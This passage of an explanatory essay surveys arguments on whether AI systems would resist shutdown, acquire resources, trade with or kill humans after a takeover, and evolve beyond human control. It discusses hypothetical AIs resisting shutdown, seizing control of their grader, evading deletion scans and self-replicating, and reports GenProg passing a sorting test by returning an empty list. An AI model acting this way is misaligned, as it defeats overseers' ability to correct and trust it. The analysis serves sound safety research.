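A small case gives the idea. Suppose a robot will end up either off or in one of n different situations in which it is on, such as making coffee, making tea or sweeping the floor. We know nothing about its goal, so it might rank these outcomes in any order, and every order is equally likely. Each of the n + 1 outcomes then has the same chance of coming first. The probability that the best outcome is one in which the robot stays on is:

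n / (n + 1)

With three such outcomes, the probability that staying on is best is 75 per cent, and with 99 it is 99 per cent. None of these goals needs to include survival. Staying on is usually best because it can lead to many outcomes, whereas shutting down leads to only one in this example.

The general proof depends on swapping rewards. If a goal ranks "off" first, swapping the rewards for "off" and "making coffee" produces a goal that ranks coffee first, under which the robot should stay on. Every goal that favours shutdown can be paired in this way with one that favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown can never be in the majority. Turner and colleagues extended this reasoning to long sequences of actions and to environments that involve chance.

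"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. The game ends when a ghost catches the player, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. For most ways of assigning rewards to those situations, the best plan avoids dying straight away, even though most of these rewards have nothing to do with the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as the average reward an agent could obtain from its position across many possible goals. If each situation is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one situation can expect 1/2, while one that can choose the better of two and stay there can expect 2/3. But more power isn't always better for a particular goal. In one of their examples, moving to the more powerful position is the best choice for only a third of random goals.

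The result about shutdown depends on several assumptions:

- The agent always follows a plan that is best for its goal.
- There are finitely many situations, and the agent knows which one it is in.
- The goal consists of rewards for being in particular situations, and every way of rearranging those rewards counts equally.
- "Off" is a single situation from which the agent can never leave, while other lasting situations are within its reach.
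- The agent cares about its average reward over the long run, so rewards in the distant future matter as much as rewards now.

Real systems do not fully meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. A trained system also may not pursue the reward its developers used to train it, just as a student who learned French to pass an exam may stop caring about exams.

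The theorem undermines one inference readers could draw from Zador and LeCun's article, that machines will be indifferent to shutdown because they did not evolve.

### What the critics dispute

#### Useful does not mean irresistible

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that fears of catastrophe depend on the much stronger claim that AIs are likely to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

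Russell's coffee robot cannot show this, because it has only one goal. If it also lost 10 points for harming a person, it would never attack anyone to save a cup of coffee. Defenders of the argument can reply that this assumes people will succeed in giving machines such goals. Thorstad thinks people are more likely to succeed than Russell supposes, because language models understand human values fairly well. He asked one to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

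The reply shows that the model could give the right answer. It is weaker evidence of how a model would act during a long task, when nobody has asked it a moral question. Tests in which agents face shutdown give better evidence of that.

Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues prove the wrong step in the argument. Resisting shutdown would make a machine bent on seizing power harder to stop, but it would not show that the machine wanted to seize power. He is right that these are different claims. A robot that locks the kitchen door to avoid being switched off controls only one room, and only briefly. However, a machine that resists correction can make its other faults last longer, even if it has no wish for power.

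#### Whether the number of goals matters

Thorstad's objection to the counting argument is harder to answer. He imagines replacing the agent's off switch with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, most goals would favour entering Dreamland if it were large enough.

In the small case above, a robot with nine ways of being on and one of being off should stay on for 90 per cent of goals. If the single "off" outcome is replaced by a Dreamland with 91 ways of counting sheep, only 9 per cent of goals favour staying out of it. If machines behaved like this, people could make them safe by building Dreamlands. If a sensible machine would instead see that all sheep-counting is much the same, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to what it will do, including when it faces ordinary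 shutdown.

Thorstad makes a similar point with a moral example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a person who thinks robbery is good, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most possible rankings put some crime first, yet he is no more likely to become a criminal.

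This is right. Developers do not pick goals at random, so n/(n + 1) is not the probability that a real machine will resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. How likely a machine is to end up with a harmful goal depends on how training works, which their model does not include.

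The objection does not undermine Russell's coffee robot example, because Russell did not count goals. He specified one harmless goal, fetching coffee, and showed what followed from it. That robot would have no reason to choose Dreamland, since there is no coffee there.

#### What follows if goals really are random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random, and finds less convergence than Bostrom does. Such an agent would tend to make choices that leave less to chance and that preserve its own desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer other agents to interact with. A coffee robot that drove everyone out of the building, for example, would have nobody to repair it.

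Cappelen and colleagues concede that some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals. They reply that they do not need a proof, because instrumental convergence is only one of several considerations they use. They think it only needs to lower the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the original claim. On Tarsney's definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or give outcomes a wider range of probabilities. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent that maximises its expected success will do at least as well in the first position, whatever its goal is. If its goal is chosen at random, it is more likely to choose the first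 position than the second.

Survival roughly fits this description. A surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, so by surviving it loses no options and keeps many others. This argument does not depend on counting outcomes, so it avoids the problem of Dreamland, which offers many outcomes but not the ones available outside. It does involve some idealisation, because a machine that sits idle still uses electricity, and its owner may have wanted it off for that reason.

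The argument also applies to few real choices, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no ranking of positions by power can always predict what an agent with an unknown goal will prefer. For example, a canteen might serve one of four dishes, chosen at random, and let you either veto one dish, which gives each of the others a 1/3 chance, or raise one dish's chance to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. Someone who dislikes only the liver should veto it, while someone who likes only the curry should raise its chance. Neither choice gives more power in general, so we can't predict what a stranger will choose without knowing something about her tastes.

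An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because that power would let it achieve almost any goal with near certainty. Tarsney concludes that agents with very different goals could accept large sacrifices or risks to gain such power, unless they already expected to do well without it. In a world with many powerful rivals, like the present one, seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. We can then predict much less about what an agent will do just from the fact that power is useful.

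Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AIs will be random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give them good ones. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and will not give way, because one of them can then be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot stop it.

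## Resource acquisition without greed

Land, electricity and metals are limited, so an AI that gathers them can leave people short even if it has no disagreement with anyone.

In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Nate Soares and fellow AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answer the objection that machines will lack the greed that humans evolved. Like Russell, they argue that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources. They think the danger comes from the work an AI does, whatever its reason for doing it.

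Clearing a forest does the same damage whatever the motive, but the motive still affects how much a system takes. Unlike a greedy man, a couple saving for a house deposit stop when they have enough. Whether an AI would stop depends on how it decides what counts as enough.

### Maximisers and the next backup

A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected score. Suppose one has the job of keeping a hospital's records safe for a year. It can store backups on separate computers, each of which has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the year, and it succeeds if at least one backup survives. If the computers fail independently, the chance of success with n backups is:

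1 − 0.1ⁿ

Success is worth 1 to the system, failure is worth 0, and each backup costs it 0.005.

| Backups | Chance of success | Gain from the last backup | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.984 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9799 |

The system stops at three backups, because a fourth would add 0.0009 to the chance of success and carry a penalty of 0.005. Without the penalty, it never has a reason to stop, because even the tenth backup raises the chance of success, though by less than one in a hundred million.

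The job in this example is modest, since it involves one hospital and one year, but the system keeps acquiring computers because it can never completely rule out failure. Unlike a greedy person, who would keep money for its own sake, the system would have no use for the extra computers if somebody could guarantee that the records were safe.

Real computers often fail together, for instance in a flood. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a flood destroys everything in a building, no number of backups there can raise the chance of success above 99 per cent. A maximiser would still have a reason to keep going, by putting backups in a second building.

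But almost every action uses up something. Making backups takes time, for example, so a system with a deadline eventually has to stop making them. The calculation shows that a maximiser doesn't need greed to keep gathering resources, but that an ordinary constraint such as limited time can make it stop early.

### Systems with a target they can meet

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely look for the best option and usually accept one that is good enough. He called this satisficing. A satisficer with a target of 95 per cent would stop at two backups, even if a third were free.

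But two hundred backups would also meet the target, just as arriving at the airport a day early satisfies a rule to be there at least an hour before a flight. A satisficer that considers small plans first will stop at two backups, while one that considers the large plan first may make all two hundred. To prevent excess, designers would have to add a second rule, such as using as few computers as possible.

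In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky doubts that an easygoing AI would stay easygoing, because it could meet its target by building a maximiser to do the job. He notes that for a very lazy person, making hard-working genies might be the laziest choice. A rule limiting how many computers the AI uses would help only if it also covered the computers the maximiser used. As with the penalties for interfering with shutdown, designers would have to think of every way around the rule.

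He also expects trained systems to end up with many goals. If ninety-nine goals have limits and one does not, the system can always do a little better with more energy. This seems right if the system puts any weight on the unlimited goal and gives up nothing to get the energy. If it must give something up, a goal with very little weight may not be worth pursuing far.

His simplest argument is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that persist with hard problems. But a customer who asks an AI to keep records safe doesn't want a bill for a thousand computers, so companies also have reason to train systems not to do more than a task needs.

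*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy an AI's preferences when this is easy to do, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. Its example is an AI that has developed an unintended preference for high scores from whatever grades its work. It compares this preference to hunger, which most people can satisfy honestly, though almost anyone might steal if they had no other way to eat.

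Suppose the AI gets its high score 95 per cent of the time by cooperating, and gets nothing if it tries to seize control of the grading and fails. Seizing control raises its expected score only if the attempt is more than 95 per cent likely to work. If the developers gave it the high score only 20 per cent of the time, a 30 per cent chance of success would be enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

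The article acknowledges that the proposal has limits. An AI vastly more powerful than people might be almost certain that it could take control. It might also have a hidden, more ambitious goal, and satisfying the easily satisfied one would leave it free to concentrate on that. An AI that gets most of its score whatever it does may also not try very hard.

### When somebody else pays

The hospital's system stopped at three backups because it bore the cost of each one. Suppose instead that the computers raise the town's electricity price, so that each backup costs the residents 0.005 and the system nothing. Going from three backups to ten would then gain the system about 0.001 and cost the residents 0.035.

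Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. If the system had to pay a tenth of that cost, it would stop at four backups. If it had to pay the full cost, it would stop at three, even though it doesn't care about the residents. So people can restrain a maximiser by changing what it pays, but only if they know what it is doing and can collect the payment.

For six decades, DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, executives discussed evidence that PFOA caused birth defects in laboratory animals, yet the company increased production and stopped only in 2013. Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, concluded from internal documents that polluting was rational for DuPont, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

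A later version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* attributes much of this to delay. Suppose prevention costs $10 million now, and the company sees a 50 per cent chance of paying $100 million in damages in 25 years. If it can earn 8 per cent a year on its money, it needs to set aside only $7.3 million today to cover the expected bill, so it pollutes. If the bill were due in five years, the company would need to set aside $34 million, and prevention would be cheaper.

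Courts, regulators and the risk to its reputation all failed to stop DuPont from polluting, partly because the company controlled most of the information about the pollution. An AI doing work that its overseers couldn't follow would have a similar advantage, because they could hardly penalize it for damage they didn't know about.

### Whether companies are a fair example

People make a company's decisions, and some of them may be very greedy, while others want a salary or the respect of their colleagues. So although a company itself feels nothing, its example doesn't prove that acquisition needs no greed.

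Still, a company can keep expanding even if none of its people are greedy. A nurse whose pension fund owns shares may not know which companies she partly owns, and she only wants a comfortable retirement. The fund manager wants to do his job properly. The director they employ may believe he has a duty to raise profits and expect to lose his position if a rival does better. All three could be satisfied with a modest income while the company keeps buying land.

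Companies are therefore a good example of acquiring resources without greed, but a poor example of doing so without feelings. The backup calculation is better evidence that acquisition doesn't require feelings, because nothing in it represents a feeling.

Employees can also restrain a company by refusing an order or telling a newspaper. That did not stop DuPont for decades, but a company that replaced its staff with AI would lose this restraint unless the AI could refuse too. Courts can also fine a company or break it up, and its managers know this. The comparison with companies is therefore most useful for AI systems that people can still penalize.

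### Comparative advantage

If an AI needed resources that people had, it might buy them instead of taking them. Some people hope that trade will protect humans even from an AI that is better at everything. They appeal to comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo worked out in the early nineteenth century. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

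| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is greater with buns. It spends 8 hours making 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 hot dogs that would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and gets buns that would have taken it 20 hours. Trading saves both countries time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods.

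The example compares trading with leaving each other alone. It assumes that neither country can take what the other has. If Freedonia could seize the 15 hot dogs without effort, it would need only 17 hours of work.

The principle also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. If an AI could do a person's daily work for ten cents' worth of electricity, it would have no reason to pay her more than ten cents. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses. Once cars had replaced them, their work no longer paid for their hay, and people sent them to glue factories. He adds that the land and sunlight people use might be worth more to a superintelligent AI than anything people could make with them.

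### Taking, trading and leaving alone

Whether a stronger party takes or trades depends on what it would gain from each and what it would lose in a fight. Suppose it would gain 10 by seizing a valley, 2 by trading with the inhabitants, and nothing by leaving them alone. If it would lose 5 in the fight, seizure nets 5 and is better than trade. If it would lose 9, seizure nets only 1, so trade is better. The two are equal when the loss is 8.

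The answer also depends on how long the benefits last. Someone who kills a cow for meat gives up its future milk. Someone who seizes land may have to fight only once and can then harvest it every year. If the valley yields 10 a year and the fight uses up 9, seizure brings a net 11 over two years, compared with 4 from trade. A patient party may therefore have more reason than an impatient one to seize land, and less reason to slaughter a cow.

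According to a summary in Truth on the Market, the 1994 article *Raid or Trade?* by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney found that Native Americans and white settlers made frequent treaties and fought few battles until about 1830, but later settled disputes mainly by warfare. The economists explained the choice by how much each side stood to lose from fighting compared with negotiating. According to The American Conservative, better weapons favoured fighting, while clear land rights that other tribes recognised favoured bargaining.

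Who bore the cost of fighting also mattered. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* recounts that settlers who wanted land before the 1840s usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Then the Mexican War gave the United States a standing army, and battles outnumbered treaties for the next three decades. If a fight costs 9 but other people pay 5 of that by funding the army, the settlers gain 6 by seizing the land, which is more than they would gain by trading. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because railways and the westward movement of the frontier also brought many changes in those years.

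Counting treaties also makes the early period look more peaceful than it was. In 1835, a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty that gave up the nation's land in the Southeast, and soldiers later drove out the majority, who had rejected it. *Settler Colonialism, Coercion, and Activism* (2020) models how trade and force can work together, and finds that settlers use violence to pay less for land. In the example above, a settler who can take the valley by force at a cost of 5 would never pay more than 5 for it, even if it is worth 10 to him. In the model, activism on behalf of Indigenous peoples can also reduce violence and increase what they receive.

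Humans could therefore trade with a powerful AI and still do badly. If the AI could seize people's resources with almost no loss to itself, as Cappelen and colleagues fear, it would have little reason to offer much in return.

### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is not because ants are weak or useless. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops and carry glue into small cracks. People can't force ants to do this work, because force only lets people kill the ants and take their crumbs.

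Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. She guesses that they would give up foraging for $5, and that for this price they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clear of crumbs. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States. Both sides would gain, but people cannot tell the ants what they want done or promise them the sugar. People cannot even agree with the ants not to poison them if they leave the kitchen.

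Grace concludes that the comparison with ants is misleading because AI can communicate with people. In the valley example, people who could not communicate with the inhabitants would not have the option worth 2. They would then do better to seize the valley, even if they lost 9 in doing so, because a net gain of 1 is better than nothing.

Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger party may still choose not to trade. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, but took their labor by force. Grace also concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything humans can. She wonders whether AI, which might work out how to talk to ants, would trade with them for longer than with people.

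Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* is partly a reply to Grace. He writes that people still keep cows because they don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful to them. Similarly, a sufficiently capable AI might replace human trading partners with better ones built from the same atoms. That would require technology far beyond anything that exists, and until an AI had it, Grace's argument would still give the AI some reason to trade.

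### Whether AI would spare people a small share

Even if people had nothing to sell, a superintelligent AI might leave them alone because it already had so much. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy.

Yudkowsky replies that the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, will not hand you $77.18, the same fraction of his wealth. He could easily afford to, but he has no particular reason to. Likewise, Yudkowsky argues, an AI that doesn't care about people gains a little by closing the gap and loses nothing it values. His conclusion follows for a maximiser like the hospital's system, which would take a free backup however little it helped.

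Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a discussion of the essay, objected to the comparison. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. Another pointed out that people would be asking to keep what they already had. In his version, Arnault takes over your small company and makes a fortune from it, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 a year it used to earn. Most people would expect him to agree because he is human, but Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI with no concern for anyone.

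The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that such an AI might kill people for their resources but thinks complete indifference is unlikely. In a comment on Soares's essay, he guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference about people would determine whether the AI killed them. He compares this with human spending: a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that protecting nature or honouring gods that most of them don't believe in.

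Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that keeping people alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying its industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. That delay would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If the AI valued human survival at a millionth of those resources, it would value saving people a thousand times as much as what it lost.

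A slight preference for sparing people might not be enough if sparing them meant a larger sacrifice. An AI willing to give up only a millionth of what it could gain would not spare people if that required giving up a thousandth. An impatient AI could regard a month's delay as a serious loss, and an AI racing others might lose if it delayed at all. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason that humanity would die after a takeover. He also worries that weaker AIs might kill people because they couldn't be sure of winning otherwise.

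Soares thinks it is almost as hard to make an AI care a little about people as to make it care a lot. The AI might care about something that only resembles people. He points out that humans trying to preserve nature might change it to suit their tastes or to spare wild animals pain, and an AI might similarly remake humans.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an AI would care about, rather than how much energy the Sun supplies. Redwood Research puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, while a commenter on its notes puts it at no more than 15 per cent. Nobody has evidence that could settle this, since the estimates concern systems that don't exist. Redwood Research's more hopeful figures still imply that, if AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, and there would be a 25 per cent chance of human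 extinction.

### Mutualism and indifference

Species of unequal strength don't always fight. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young alone, although they could easily catch them. The wolves seem to hunt rodents more easily among the herd. Humans could kill off honeybees but keep them in hives because bees make honey and pollinate crops. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species mutualism.

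People and AI systems now benefit each other, as beekeepers and bees do. People get useful work from the systems, and the systems still depend on people for hardware. But a beekeeper protects his bees because nothing else pollinates an orchard as cheaply. If a machine did it better, the bees would have to rely on people's affection, as horses mostly do in rich countries.

A stronger party may also find it easier to avoid a weaker one than to destroy it. Swimmers who meet jellyfish get out of the water, and few want to exterminate the species. Better technology needn't change this, since it might make jellyfish easier to avoid as well as easier to kill. An AI that found people troublesome could likewise avoid them, especially if it could get its energy somewhere they didn't live.

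Avoidance often takes less effort than killing, but that doesn't tell us how likely humans and AI are to avoid each other. Humans ignore or avoid far more species than they exploit, mostly because those species have nothing humans want. But when a rancher clears a forest, the jaguars living there lose their habitat. An AI that needed only a few computers might never compete with people for anything, whereas one that always had a use for more energy would be more likely to want the energy that people use.

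An agent can harm others through indifference, even when it isn't competing with them. Most people never think about plankton and want nothing from them. Yet carbon dioxide from cars and power stations makes seawater more acidic, which makes it harder for some plankton to build their shells.

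## How evolution or training could give AI drives

AI systems might acquire drives even if nobody intends it, although Zador and LeCun expect machines to have no survival instinct because machines never went through natural selection. Systems that are good at spreading could displace the rest. Systems that learn from human writing could pick up human motives, and training that rewards them for finishing tasks could make them keep going even when there is no point.

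### Selection without a designer

*The Selfish Machine* uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. None of these requires genes or living things, so software can meet them.

When systems are copied along with their traits, traits that lead to more copies become more common, whether or not anyone benefits. Suppose a company runs 100 AI assistants. Half are easy to uninstall, and half are hard to uninstall because they connect to many other programs. Every year the managers remove half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, then replace them with copies of the survivors. After one year, the hard ones make up 45 of the 70 survivors, or 64 per cent. After five years, they make up about 95 per cent, even though none of the assistants tried to survive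 and no manager wanted software that was hard to remove.

In 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built a digital world called Tierra, in which programs evolved to exploit one another. *The Artificial Life Lesson* describes how Ray started with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The simulated computer gave each copy some processor time and deleted programs when the memory filled up. Ray had chosen the instructions so that a program would usually still run after a random change.

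Within hours, some descendants needed only 45 instructions. Then parasites appeared, which had lost their own copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. According to The Brighter Side of News, resistant hosts also evolved, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites.

Like the rabies virus, Ray's programs exploited other programs without having a goal and presumably without feeling anything. But they could copy themselves from the start, and nobody chose which of them would reproduce, whereas people mostly choose which AI systems are copied.

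### Evolution or domestication

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions, because there will be many different AIs, developers will base new ones on old ones, and the most successful will spread. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts three processes as reproduction: fine-tuning (training an existing model further), distillation (training one model to imitate another) and training the next generation of models.

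Hendrycks expects competition to favour harmful traits. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. If the less scrupulous AI makes more money, other companies will copy it. An AI that its owners find hard to switch off will also tend to stay in use. Hendrycks calls such AIs selfish because they spread at people's expense, whatever their intentions. He thinks they would outcompete safer AIs even if some developers were careful.

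In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions also hold when a breeder decides which dogs mate, but this kind of selection has made many dogs meek and obedient, because people often killed dogs that attacked them or refused to breed from them. They argue that selection is likely to produce selfishness only when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses what reproduces.

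Boudry and Friederich tell the two apart by who controls reproduction. They note that many biologists consider house cats only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. In the office example, if managers removed nine in ten of the awkward assistants instead of one in ten, the awkward kind's share would fall from 50 to 17 per cent in a year.

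This is a good answer to the claim that selection by itself makes AI selfish, but it is less reassuring about competition. The managers in the original example controlled all the copying, but because they were saving themselves trouble, they still ended up with software they could hardly get rid of. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition need not reward danger. They point out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. But an AI's faults may go unnoticed for years, unlike a plane crash, which is hard to hide.

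They also stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill.

### Side effects of breeding

Breeders who select for one trait can also get others that come with it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes small markets in which 20 AI agents earned money by answering arithmetic questions. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a prompt copied from one of the five most profitable agents and then altered.

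In one market, agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced but were not fined for wrong answers. Over 25 rounds, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. In another market, which fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though this could have been chance.

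Nobody told the agents how the market worked or whether their answers were right, so they could not have planned this. The prompts that spread were ones that led to short answers, which were usually wrong. But careless arithmetic is not a drive, and a paying customer would soon notice the mistakes. The researchers also wrote the rules and did the copying, so the agents count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test.

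A breeder's test can also reward the wrong thing. *The Artificial Life Lesson* describes GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving it. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested only whether the output was in order. GenProg rewrote the program to return an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Szathmáry, the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and people lose control. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, though Ray's programs could not leave Tierra.

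Boudry answered in a letter that *PNAS* published in July, along with a reply from the three researchers. The letter condenses the argument of Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes their paper at length.

#### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and his colleagues think AI is getting close to evolving without human control, though they don't claim it already is. They also consider breeding AI riskier than breeding animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, this is because farmers select animals for traits that do little to help them escape human control, such as milk production, while AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive them or escape.

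Boudry replies that programmers have been making chess computers cleverer for decades without making them any harder to control. The comparison is as weak here as it was for shutdown, because an agent can do far more than move chess pieces. But Boudry is right that being better able to escape doesn't give a system a reason to escape.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. However, a breeder who misjudged a puppy had only one bad dog, whereas a popular model that does ten million tasks a day and fails once in a million will fail about ten times a day.

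#### Many breeders

Some companies publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can copy and alter the models. The *PNAS* paper argues that this resembles ecology more than farming. Even if a company selects for obedience, social media platforms may select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals may select for skill at attack.

Boudry compares AI development to the breeding of dogs and crops, which thousands of people did without any central plan. Because they wanted different things, they produced many different breeds, and he thinks varied human wishes likewise make it less likely that AIs will all become selfish. This argument works for traits on which people disagree, but nearly everybody wants an AI to be capable, so thousands of breeders would push that trait in the same direction. Boudry accepts that criminals may breed harmful AIs,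 but he attributes the harm to human intentions, not to evolution.

#### Escape from control

According to the HUN-REN Centre, the researchers also warn that imperfect attempts to control reproduction favour whatever escapes them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet, and ten of them can avoid a scan that deletes 99 per cent of the others. Those ten start as 0.001 per cent of the population, then make up 0.1 per cent after one scan, 9 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. If all the survivors copy themselves at the same rate between scans, the copying doesn't change these percentages, but the number of programs grows and further scans delete few of them.

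Boudry accepts that people would probably struggle to eliminate such programs, but he doubts that the programs would destroy humanity. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a disaster on that scale, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But most parasites need their hosts to live, whereas an AI that could run its own power stations and factories would not need people. Boudry also admits that humans drove several large ice-age animals to extinction. He expects a different outcome with AI because people would have obedient AIs on their side.

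#### What they agree on

Both sides think the most important factor is who controls reproduction. They agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. They disagree about how close the danger is and how much people should give up to avoid it.

Müller and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that banning a technology also causes deaths. He blames excessive caution about nuclear energy for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he allows that a risk to civilisation might justify an exception.

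### What would show that AI is evolving

Müller and his colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by breaking into other computers, but say that this behavior did not yet result from evolution. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies its own weights exactly cannot evolve, because all its copies are the same.

To get variation, Hintze built tiny language models that reproduce by writing out a text. The text is both a program that trains a new model and the passage the new model learns to repeat. Mistakes in repeating it are the mutations. Hintze began one population with a poor copier. Only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Each model had the same computing budget, so models that copied accurately and used little computation left more working offspring. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of offspring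 were exact copies.

Traits that did not affect reproduction decayed. One line of models carried 100 facts that played no part in selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions about them. If AI systems reproduced without human control, any concern for people that developers had trained into them might decay too, unless it helped them spread. The decay might be slow, though. A commenter on Boudry's essay says that feral dogs, whose ancestors were tame, are still more likely to lick people than to bite them.

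Hintze's models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. He concludes that reproduction through training is still too difficult and expensive for a large model, and that people would easily notice if one tried it in secret.

Evolution could begin without a large model retraining itself. The agents Pilgrim and colleagues studied all ran on identical weights, and their prompts evolved within 25 rounds. The same could happen to agents that run on exact copies of one model and keep their own instructions, notes and tools.

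Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to examine the whole agent as well as the model. They list five things to check:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to those copies
- whether anything alters them along the way
- whether some versions last longer or spread further than others
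- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources

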